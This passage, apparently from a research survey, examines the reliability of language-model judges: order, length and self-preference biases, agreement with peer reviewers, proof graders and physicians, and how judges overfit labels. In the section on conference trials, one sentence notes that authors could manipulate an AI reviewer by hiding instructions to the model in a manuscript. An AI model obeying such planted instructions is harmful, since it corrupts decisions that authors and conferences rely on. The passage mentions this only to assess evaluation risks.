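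Judges' verdicts are also repeatable, so a developer can score the first and the thousandth version of a program by nearly the same standard. Sixteen of Norman and colleagues' judges had an average test–retest reliability of 0.94 on MT-Bench (1 means identical verdicts every time). One model can also handle many tasks. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the average toxicity ratings of general-purpose judges were off by 0.16 points, compared with 1.03 for Detoxify and 0.82 for Perspective API, two classifiers built to detect toxicity.

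A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.99, the highest that Norman and colleagues measured, but it also had one of the strongest biases towards a particular position, so running it again would mostly reproduce the same mistakes.

### Order of presentation

To measure the effect of order, researchers show the judge the same two answers in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in a given position, across both orders. A full test needs both numbers, because a judge whose flips favour the first position as often as the second has no position bias by this definition, but its verdicts on those pairs are still unreliable.

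In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had AI judges compare pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, and then compare them again with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so 24% of the time and chose whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart.

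Recent judges vary widely in position bias. In Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench results, it was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. A bias of 19 points means one position won about 69% of the time. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the comparisons were harder for most judges. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these figures may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

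The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and accept a winner only if it wins both times. This doubles the cost, and verdicts that change with the order become ties, which leaves the better answer undecided. Randomising the order is cheaper and works when the goal is to rank systems, because the bias then helps each system about equally often, but single verdicts remain unreliable. Adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% in the 2023 test, at four times the cost. Developers can also avoid the problem by having the judge score each answer separately, as in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental hygiene chatbot.

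### Length and formatting

People often have good reasons to prefer longer answers, so a test for length bias has to keep the content fixed. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judged the padded version better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) applied a similar test to judges that handle both images and text. These judges were more vulnerable to padding than to a change of order, and some strongly favoured the wordier answer.

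Norman and colleagues measured length bias differently, as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. On MT-Bench this correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias has become much smaller since 2023. They caution that they used only one prompt and one definition of the bias.

The correlation is surprisingly low, given how well surface features predict the human votes in MT-Bench. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and character patterns. The best predictor matched 67.4% of the votes, where guessing would match 50%, possibly because people preferred longer answers. A judge that agrees with most of those votes should show some link with length too. The near-zero correlation may therefore result from how Norman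 and colleagues calculated it, and padding tests are better evidence.

Surface patterns in the labels also make agreement less impressive. A judge that matches 85% of MT-Bench votes is 35 points above guessing but only about 18 points above a program that looks at surface features. Trying to fix the problem can make it worse. RewardBench restricted the length of the better answers so that long answers would not have an advantage, but Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer is now right on 59.7% of the pairs.

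Formatting can change a score too. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, reformatted chatbot answers without changing their meaning and measured how much four older judges' scores changed. They also ran each judge five times on unchanged answers, to separate the effect of formatting from random variation between runs. The formatting effect was generally fairly large and differed considerably between judges.

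One remedy pulls all the judge's scores towards a central value, so that reformatting moves them less, and then adds random noise. This guarantees that a change of the kind tested will rarely move the scores by more than a set amount. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The guarantee limits how much confidence a user places in small differences between scores. It doesn't bring the scores closer to people's, and it covers only the set of answers on which the developer measured the effect.

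### A judge's own and familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate text that it wrote. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve high scores. Zheng and colleagues used human votes as the standard. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. However, both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to confirm self-preference. A better test would change which model wrote an answer without changing the answer's quality, but they saw no easy way to do that.

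In the more recent *MM-JudgeBias*, judges still tended to give their own outputs higher scores, though average scores alone cannot show how much of the difference was deserved. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research linking this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to whether a model from the same family wrote it. If so, hiding which model wrote a text won't help, and a judge from another company may still favour text that resembles what it would have written.

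A panel of judges from different model families can reduce self-preference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 experiment in which a panel of smaller, more varied models matched people better than a single judge did, showed less self-preference and cost less. Panels help less when their members make the same mistakes, as Han and Kim's judges may have done.

### Correcting errors with human labels

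Developers can also use human labels to measure a judge's systematic errors, then adjust its verdicts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that groups comparisons by the order of the answers, their relative length and whether either came from the judge's own model family. Within each group, the method compares the judge's confidence that people will prefer the first answer with how often they actually did.

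Suppose a judge is 80% confident in answers from its own model family, but people prefer those answers only 65% of the time. The method lowers the judge's confidence to about 65%. If people preferred those answers only 45% of the time, the correction would reverse the verdict, so the method can improve accuracy as well as reduce bias. It did both on five preference datasets. It can also use a numerical representation of the text to find errors that nobody specified in advance, though specifying a group gives a stronger guarantee.

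The correction is only as good as the human labels, so if people vote for padded answers, the corrected judge will favour them as well. The correction also removes errors only on average within a group, so a particular verdict may still change when the order of the answers is reversed.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a more direct approach that requires access to a model's internal workings. It finds the patterns of internal activity that carry order and length bias and switches them off. The same patterns could also be used to strengthen the bias.

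### Whether verdicts follow the content

A judge that gives every answer the same verdict will pass any test in which the verdict should stay the same, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether verdicts change when they should. The property they chose was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence.

Some of Chen and colleagues' edits widened a claim's scope, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others strengthened the claim by removing a word such as "may" or adding one such as "substantially". Neutral edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Three people labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if a majority agreed it had the intended effect, which left 246 edits that changed the meaning and 96 neutral ones. They dropped all the padding edits because the annotators could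 not reliably agree on whether the extra words changed the claim, a difficulty that also affects tests of length bias.

Seven judges scored the sentences. Chen and colleagues converted each judge's scores into verdicts, using a cut-off at which at least 90% of the neutral edits left the verdict unchanged. On average, 94.5% of neutral edits left it unchanged, but only 31.9% of the edits that changed the meaning also changed the verdict. That second share was highest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 56.1%, and lowest for Llama 4 Scout, at 9.3%.

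Judges were worse at detecting overconfidence than overgeneralisation. The verdict changed for 26.2% of the edits that strengthened a claim and 38.3% of those that widened its scope, and all seven judges detected strengthened claims less often. They detected the removal of a hedge least often, at 21.0%, so a writing program could usually delete "may" from an uncertain claim without these judges marking it down.

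Chen and colleagues tested only one property, and their seven judges were mostly small, cheap models, so stronger judges may do better. The scoring scale may also explain part of the result. Some judges used only a few distinct grades, so a small change in a claim may not have changed its grade.

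## How closely judges match experts in peer review, proof grading and professional work

An AI judge of specialist work has to notice errors that a casual reader would miss, and few people can provide reliable labels for testing it. Researchers have collected such labels for research papers, mathematical proofs and medical answers. On some of these tasks, AI judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but overall agreement rates often obscure large differences in the kinds of mistakes they make.

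### Predicting conference decisions

The AI Scientist is a program that writes machine-learning papers and reviews them. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes its first reviewer, which runs on GPT-4o and follows the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. GPT-4o reads the text of a paper, writes a review with scores and a decision, and goes over the review five times. The program collects five such reviews, and GPT-4o then weighs them as an area chair would at a conference. Each review costs 25 to 50 cents.

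The researchers compared the models' verdicts with ICLR's decisions on 500 papers from 2022. When the models made their own decisions, their standards differed widely. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of those it had accepted. The researchers therefore set a threshold on each model's overall score (6 for GPT-4o, 8 for Sonnet) and accepted the papers that reached it.

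In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested a later reviewer, which runs on o4-mini, on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a separate set from 2025. The decisions on the 2025 papers came too late for o4-mini to have memorised them. The human figures in the table come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and measure how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's.

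| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepted | Share of accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 31% | 39% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that their AI reviewer performs on a par with people. Its balanced accuracy is similar to theirs, but it tends to accept too many papers, while human reviewers tend to accept too few. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and would normally accept 320, which is about ICLR's acceptance rate in 2025. With its error rates from that year, the o4-mini reviewer would accept about 620 papers, more than half of which the conference would reject. A second human committee would accept about 270. Raising the reviewer's threshold would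 reduce the number it accepts, but it would also reject more of the papers that the conference wanted.

Both AI reviewers also beat people on the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the judge's acceptances that the conference also accepted) with recall $R$ (the share of the conference's acceptances that the judge found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

*The AI Scientist* calls its reviewer's F1 score of 0.57 superhuman because humans scored 0.49. But F1 favours lenient judges, and Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.55 while accepting nearly every paper. The conference accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 set, so accepting every paper would score 0.61, not far below the o4-mini reviewer's 0.67. That reviewer's accuracy was also modest. It judged 65% of the papers from 2017 to 2024 correctly, exactly what rejecting them all would have scored, and 63% of those from 2025, where rejecting them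 all would have scored 56%.

The comparison of scores has a different problem. On the 2022 papers, the GPT-4o reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.14. As with Narayanan's summaries, an average is an easier target than an individual. If two reviewers correlate at 0.14 and are otherwise interchangeable, one reviewer should correlate with the average of three others at

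$$\frac{0.14}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.14)/3}} \approx 0.21.$$

On equal terms, then, the AI reviewer was probably slightly worse than a person.

The results also depend heavily on the model. *GUIDE* (2025) ran the AI Scientist's first reviewer with other models on ICLR 2025 papers. The reviewer's accuracy was 41% with DeepSeek-R1, 43% with QwQ-32B and 61% with GPT-4.1-nano. The study's own model, GUIDE-7B, reached 69%. If the test papers had the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%, rejecting all of them would have been 68% accurate.

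### Whether the reviews are sound

A judge can predict acceptance decisions without being able to review papers. Accepted and rejected papers differ in many ways that a model can pick up from the text, so it may correctly reject a paper for the wrong reasons. For example, one of the AI Scientist's own papers described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although a higher error is worse. The AI reviewer listed five weaknesses, including the large amount of computing required and the narrow choice of datasets. These were fair points, but the reviewer missed the false improvement.

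*CoCoReviewBench* (2026) scores reviews of 3,900 papers for completeness and correctness. It scores human reviewers by the same measures, which gives a baseline that accept-or-reject accuracy can't provide.

There is even less evidence on machine-written papers. Yamada and colleagues used their AI reviewer to compare papers written with different models, and found that newer models write better ones. Human reviewers saw only three of the AI Scientist's papers, too few to show whether the AI reviewer ranks machine-written work correctly. The team had picked out these three and submitted them to an ICLR workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team's own researchers agreed that one paper was good enough for the workshop, but thought none was good enough for the main conference.

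The largest comparison of AI judges with scientists covers research ideas rather than finished papers. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the research questions in the scientists' own recent preprints. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Three AI judges then rated hypotheses with the same instructions. None of the judges, including one that could search the web, had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any of these qualities.

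The judges' main fault was leniency. Scientists rated weak ideas harshly, whereas the AI judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Telling them to use the extremes hardly helped. The judges also rated machine-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), but the scientists' ratings don't support such a gap. A search that used these judges to filter research ideas would discard very few.

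Training on expert labels worked better. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. On new pairs in biology, the model correctly predicted 69% of the time which hypothesis the scientist would find more novel, and it did nearly as well at predicting which one the scientist would find more probable. They compare this with conference reviewers, who agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers and different people scored them, while the reward model predicted one person's preference between two short ideas.

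### Citations as a second standard

If decisions are partly arbitrary, a judge might do better to predict something else, such as citations. Zhao and colleagues tested this with APRES, the system that searches for a rubric to predict citations. They found that human review scores were almost useless for the task. Predictions from those scores were off by nearly 5 citations on average, compared with 5.3 for a program that guessed the average for every paper. The best rubrics, one of which had over 60 items, reduced the error to about 1.9.

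These errors are hard to interpret because papers in the dataset averaged only 2.07 citations. Predicting zero for every paper would give an average error of 2.07 across the dataset, but Zhao and colleagues do not include that baseline. The weakness of review scores is easier to believe because Cortes and Lawrence found something similar at NeurIPS. Among high-scoring papers, scores were a poor guide to later citations. Low-scoring papers did tend to have less impact, so reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at telling good ones from excellent ones.

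Ratings based on the APRES rubric also match conference decisions to some extent. Zhao and colleagues had language models write reviews using the rubric and then compare papers in pairs, up to 20,000 times. They turned the wins and losses into ratings with a system designed for chess players. Most of the low-rated papers had been rejected, and the papers chosen for talks were mostly rated near the top.

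They then treated each model as a committee that accepted the top 25% of papers. Two runs of one model, or two models from one company, usually disagreed on fewer papers than the two NeurIPS committees had. Models from different companies did not always disagree less than the committees, and some pairs disagreed on more than 37.5% of papers, the rate expected if two committees each accepted 25% by lottery. The low disagreement between models from one company may therefore reflect shared tendencies more than a shared ability to judge quality.

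### Trials at conferences

Conferences have so far tried AI as an assistant, and their trials test whether its comments are useful rather than whether its verdicts are right. According to Zhao and colleagues, the AAAI conference began a pilot for 2026 in which authors receive an AI-written review alongside the human ones. At ICLR 2025, a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews gave human reviewers AI feedback on their drafts, which helped them write more specific and actionable reviews. At NeurIPS 2024, an AI assistant checked papers against the conference's checklist, and 70% of the authors surveyed revised their papers as a result.

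An AI assistant's bad suggestion does limited harm, because a reviewer or author can ignore it. If an AI judge made the decisions, authors would also have a reason to tailor their papers to it. Zhao and colleagues mention one crude method, hiding instructions to the model in the manuscript.

### Grading mathematical proofs

Proofs should suit an AI judge better than papers, since a proof is either valid or not and olympiad graders work from detailed marking schemes. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, published two tests of proof grading based on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). One of them, IMO-GradingBench, supplied the labelled proofs for the mathematics grader in *Hyperagents*. It contains 1,000 machine-written solutions that human experts had graded from 0 to 7. Because exact marks are noisy, Luong and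 colleagues group them into four classes, each with one representative grade:

| Class | Representative grade | Experts' marks included | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 7 | Complete and rigorous |
| Almost | 6 | 4–6 | Minor errors |
| Partial | 1 | 1–3 | Mostly wrong, with some relevant results |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 | Wrong or irrelevant |

The classes are roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Luong and colleagues gave models only the problem and the solution. The most accurate, o3, chose the right class for 54.0% of the solutions. The model with the smallest average error, a version of Gemini Deep Think, was off by 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points. A grader that always chose the right class would still be off by 3.9% on average, because each class is converted to a single score, so a proof that experts gave 4 points counts as a 6.

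The 1,000 solutions cover at most 30 problems, since they all come from the advanced half of a 60-problem collection. That is an average of at least 33 solutions per problem. A judge that misunderstands one problem is likely to misgrade many of its solutions, so the benchmark holds less information than its size suggests. If there are $m$ solutions per problem and the judge's errors on the same problem have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ solutions are worth about

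$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m = 33$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 1,000 solutions are worth about 240.

The second test looks far more favourable. ProofAutoGrader prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and the problem's marking guidelines, and asks for a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7. Luong and colleagues used it to grade solutions from 14 public models to all 60 problems. The models' average grades from ProofAutoGrader correlated with their average grades from experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems that Google DeepMind built while preparing for the 2025 olympiad, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

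Two differences explain most of the contrast with 54%. ProofAutoGrader has a reference solution, and averaging over 30 problems cancels many of the errors on single proofs. Luong and colleagues changed both at once, so we cannot tell from their results how much each contributes. The 14 models also ranged from 3% to 66% of the available points on the advanced problems, and even a rough grader can rank models that differ this much.

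Relying on a single grade from ProofAutoGrader is still risky. It tends to give marks that are too high, and it can miss a logical error in a fluent argument. One solver wrongly concluded from $A \ge B$ and $A \ge C$ that $B \ge C$. The human grader gave the proof 0, but ProofAutoGrader accepted the step. It can also grade unusual methods too harshly. Another solver used an approach that wasn't in the marking guidelines and left a condition out of a key lemma. The human grader saw that the gap was easy to fill and gave 6 points, while ProofAutoGrader marked the lemma as false and gave 0. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human graders whenever an individual grade matters.

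A later study, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), found closer agreement. It built a system for solving competition problems and ran it with two Gemini models. Olympiad medallists and mathematicians graded one full run with each model without knowing the automatic grader's scores, and the two sets of scores were highly consistent. The comparison covers only one solving method, and the study warns that the automatic grader can be less accurate on machine-written proofs.

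Mathematicians also disagree with each other. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several experts independently graded answers to 18 questions. They gave the same overall grade on a four-point scale 56.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. They agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of cases, but on whether the answer contained faulty logic in only 66.7%. The 54.0% that o3 scored on four equal classes corresponds to a similar kappa of 0.39, but this doesn't show that o3 grades as well as an expert, because research proofs are harder to grade than olympiad proofs and have no standard solution to check against.

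### Health care and rubric-based grading

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies and finds that AI judges agreed less with experts as tasks became less structured. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for checking clinical documents and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, but these ranges are only a rough guide because the studies measured agreement in different ways.

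HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, involved 262 physicians. Li and colleagues report its agreement as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same one. Agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. In MedHELM, another medical benchmark, the intraclass correlation, which measures how close raters' scores are to each other, was 0.47 between a panel of language models and clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. The panel had an advantage over a single clinician because combining several models' scores removes some random error.

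Li and colleagues conclude from such results that disagreement among experts limits how well a judge can perform, but the committee example showed that a judge can exceed that limit. Also, a judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other may still make more dangerous mistakes than they do.

Of the 49 studies, 36 reported no tests for bias. Three tested whether the order of the answers mattered, two whether judges favoured their own output, and one whether they favoured longer answers. One study looked at differences by race, gender or income. The median number of human evaluators was two across all the studies, and three when the 13 studies with none are excluded. With two or three evaluators, it is hard to distinguish a judge's errors from one physician's unusual opinions.

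The choice of judge makes this worse. Thirty-six studies used OpenAI's GPT models as judges, and 27 of them used no other family. Li and colleagues point out that if one GPT model writes a clinical text and another grades it, both may share a gap in medical knowledge, and the judge will then approve the resulting error. A physician might catch the error if the study includes one as a reviewer.

Many AI judges of professional work, including those for HealthBench, grade each rubric item separately. This makes each decision simpler but can make the overall verdict unstable. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific research problems, requires a submission to pass every relevant item, so one changed rating can reverse the result. If a judge repeats its rating of each item 98% of the time and the changes are independent, it will repeat all its ratings on a 20-item submission only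 $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$ of the time. *Into the Unknown* measured this effect by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade 52 submissions four times, and checking agreement on single items separately from agreement on the final decision.

### A legal case in which the disagreement may be a virtue

All these comparisons treat the expert's verdict as the standard, but in law the experts may depart from the rules they are supposed to apply. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a language model an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

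The case concerned a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes. The experimenters varied the officer's character and the precedent, an earlier decision that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The officer was either remorseful and had later worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and mocked the court. The experimenters assumed that his character, unlike the precedent, was legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions.

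The federal judges were swayed by sympathy and showed no significant tendency to follow precedent, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy. The difference was clearest when the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 40% of the federal judges. Law students in a follow-up experiment upheld it 91% of the time.

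GPT-4o did badly if the federal judges' verdicts are the labels, but better than the judges if the labels are what the law requires. Posner and Saran reject the second reading. They argue that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks it the better judge must also think that students are better judges than professionals. They add that good judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an unjust or absurd result, so this apparent weakness may be a strength.

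Experienced judges can be better than students overall and still give too much weight to a defendant's character in one case, which weakens the argument from the students. The evidence is also narrow. The 31 judges were split among four versions of a single appeal, about eight per version, and had an hour to decide. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it, and a defendant's remorse could arguably bear on what he had intended. GPT-4o read summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out some of the details that aroused sympathy.

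Posner and Saran repeated the test with newer models and different settings. The results were closer to the students' than to the federal judges' in 12 of the 14 repetitions, though some models that read the full documents responded to sympathy. All of these tests concern a single case.

None of the federal judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They cited statutes and precedents, as GPT-4o did. A model trained on their opinions would learn the reasons judges give in public, while a model trained on their verdicts could also learn the effect of sympathy. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons for upholding the conviction and then reversed it, apparently by mistake. A stand-in shouldn't copy those mistakes, but doing so would raise its percentage agreement with the judges.

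How a model judge should be tested depends on its use. A lawyer deciding whether to appeal needs a forecast of what the court will do, including the effect of a sympathetic client, and should test the model against real verdicts. Someone who wants a model to decide cases must first say which considerations should count. They can then vary one consideration at a time and check whether the model's verdict responds as it should. This is a better test than agreement with experts when the experts' own verdicts depend on the wrong considerations.

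Outcomes can sometimes show whose judgment was more accurate. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A statistical model predicted this risk better than the judges did, and its developers estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. However, some judges had also considered the seriousness of the crime, which the law did not allow, so part of their apparent error came from pursuing a different aim.

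Proof graders share an aim, and when ProofAutoGrader and a human disagree about a lemma, a third mathematician can check it. Conference reviewers try to reward sound work, new ideas and future influence together, and their decisions do not record how they weighed these goals. A paper judge that matches those decisions has learned to decide as past committees did. This is useful to an author choosing where to submit, but it is a weaker reason to let the judge decide what good research is.

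## How a judge overfits the human labels it is built from

A judge fitted to past conference decisions can learn what committees generally value, but it can also learn coincidental patterns in its training papers that raise its score only on those papers. Which of these patterns it learns depends on whether developers adjust its weights, instructions or code, and on how much of each label they can see while doing so.

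### Training weights on preferences

A reward model's scores depend on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. A training algorithm adjusts them to lower the Bradley–Terry loss, which for $N$ labelled pairs is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i}).$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the model's score for the preferred response in pair $i$ minus its score for the other response. For each pair, the algorithm computes a change to every weight, scaled by $1-\sigma(\Delta_i)$, so the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence. Some of these will be pairs that a rater labelled carelessly.

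Minimising the loss can also make the judge too certain where people are divided. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A lead of 0.85 for A corresponds to that probability. But if the dataset contains a single vote on this pair, for A, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, from 0.36 at a lead of 0.85 to 0.02 at a lead of 4. On new votes from the same people, the average loss is 1.22 at a lead of 4, 0.61 at a lead of 0.85, and 0.69 for a model that scores the two answers equally. The overfitted model therefore does worse than the one that scores them equally, even though it ranks the more popular answer higher. If the single vote had been for B, it would also have ranked the answers in the wrong order.

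A model can also lower its loss on many pairs at once by using a shortcut. If longer answers happened to win 60% of the training pairs, the model can easily lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher. Held-out pairs will reveal the shortcut if the pattern was a fluke of the training sample, but not if the whole dataset shares it, as with the surface features that predicted 67.4% of the votes in MT-Bench.

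### Rewriting a prompt or rubric

Developers improve a prompted judge by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model's weights. The person or program doing the rewriting usually sees the items the judge got wrong and their correct labels. Suppose the judge rejected a biology paper for its small experiments, but the conference had accepted it. The person or program might add a rule that small experiments are acceptable in biology. The rule could reflect a real convention of the field or one lenient committee, and a single case can't show which. After thirty such corrections, the rubric may consist largely of exceptions.

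*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricForge, a system that automates this process. Its judge reads the record of an AI agent's attempt at a customer-service task and decides whether the agent succeeded. The labels come from a check of the final database, not from people, so they should be less noisy than most human verdicts. In each round, the judge applies a rubric to four training runs. A language model then reads the judge's mistakes and rewrites the rubric, with instructions to describe visible signs of success or failure. The system chooses its final rubric by agreement with the labels on 26 validation runs.

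Validation agreement rose from 17 to 20 of the 26 runs. On 62 test runs from tasks the search had not used, the final rubric was right 77.4% of the time and the generic starting rubric 72.6%. That is a difference of three runs, and three disagreements would all favour the same rubric by chance one time in four.

Quinn and colleagues put more weight on the type of error. The final rubric passed 6 of the 52 failed runs and the starting rubric passed 9. They describe this as about half as often, but it is a reduction of one third. Even that reduction may be due to the scarcity of successes. Only about 15% of all the runs succeeded, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would be right on 83.9% of the test set, more often than either rubric. A search for higher agreement will therefore tend to favour strict rubrics, whatever their criteria. The final rubric passed 8 test runs, while the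 starting one passed 11, of which 9 were failures. If three of those 11 passes were changed to fails at random, all three would be failed runs about half the time.

Three of the five criteria in the final rubric also made no difference to the test results when removed one at a time. Removing the one about tool errors raised accuracy slightly, to 79.0%. Putting four labelled examples in the prompt, instead of rewriting the rubric, did more harm. Accuracy fell to 61.3%, and the judge passed 17 failed runs.

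### Editing the judge's code

Much more of Zhang and colleagues' evolving paper judge could be changed. The program that edited the judge could rewrite its prompts, the way it read a model's reply, its tools and memory, and the number and order of its calls to the model. The editing program could not change the labels, the scoring program or the underlying model, but it could read how earlier versions of the judge had performed on each training paper.

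Code can overfit in every way that a prompt can, and it can also store exact values. Suppose a judge gives each paper a score from 1 to 10, and the editor picks the cut-off that gets the most training papers right. If the conferences accepted half of the papers in the pool but 58 of the 100 in the training split, that cut-off will probably be too lenient for the next hundred papers. An imbalance at least this large, in either direction, occurs in about 13% of random samples of 100. At the extreme, the editor could store the decision for each training paper in the code.

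Developers can ask the editor not to write rules for single cases. One baseline that Zhang and colleagues tested included an instruction that improvements should not be specific to any particular task. Their own system started with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, but some of the changes to their best paper judge were still general. For example, a request for step-by-step reasoning and better handling of malformed replies contain no information about individual papers.

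### Whether judges overfit more than coding agents

Zhang and colleagues added validation splits for their judges because, they write, AI judges "are more likely to overfit to the training data". They report no experiment that tests this claim by comparing judges with agents scored by running code.

Their coding results are consistent with the claim. During the search, the agents' score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on the training tasks and from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark, most of which they had not seen. The gap between the two scores hardly grew, from 5.6 percentage points to 7.3. But running code to get the score does not prevent overfitting. In the same comparison for an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the gap grew from nothing to 7.3 points. The terminal agents in *DarwinX* also did far worse on held-out tasks than on the search tasks, although an automatic check scored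 them.

The evidence on judges is just as mixed. The tuned faithfulness prompt lost much of its agreement with human labels on new items when DeepSeek was the judge, but almost none when Kimi was. A fair test would evolve judges and coding agents with equal numbers of tasks and rounds, then compare how much each one's performance drops from training to test.

There are still plausible reasons to expect judges to overfit more, although Zhang and colleagues do not give any. One is that the labels are noisy. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. If a committee gives the less common verdict on a paper with probability $q$, two committees disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is between $q$ and $2q$. So between 11.5% and 23% of such labels record a verdict that most committees would not have given. Even an ideal judge would match at most about 88.5%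 of the labels on average, and a training accuracy well above that would suggest the judge had fitted the noise. Test suites are more consistent, since the same program usually gets the same result.

A judge can also easily get binary verdicts right by luck. If an edit reverses its verdicts on ten of 100 papers, and each reversal is as likely to correct a mistake as to create one, accuracy will still rise by four points or more about one time in six, making the edit look like an improvement. By contrast, a random change to a program almost never makes a failing test pass, although an agent at the edge of its ability may solve some tasks on one attempt and fail them on the next.

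Loose written criteria could make this worse. An editor can interpret "novel" or "significant" to fit almost any past decision, whereas a program that returns the wrong number is wrong under any interpretation. Scarcity of labels does not distinguish the judges from the coding agents here, since the judges had 100 training papers and the coding agents had only 60 training tasks.

### How much a prompt can memorise

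Against all this, a short prompt on a frozen model seems to have little room for memorising anything. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, turned this intuition into a mathematical guarantee. Let $r(\theta)$ be the error rate of prompt $\theta$ on $n$ labelled items and $R(\theta)$ its error rate on new items of the same kind. Let $P(\theta)$ be the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

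$$R(\theta) \le r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{-\log P(\theta) + \log(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

The guarantee holds for every prompt at once, so it applies however the developer found theirs. It works because only a few prompts can have a high probability, which leaves few chances for one of them to fit the labels by luck. There are far more long or strange prompts, so the guarantee is weaker for them.

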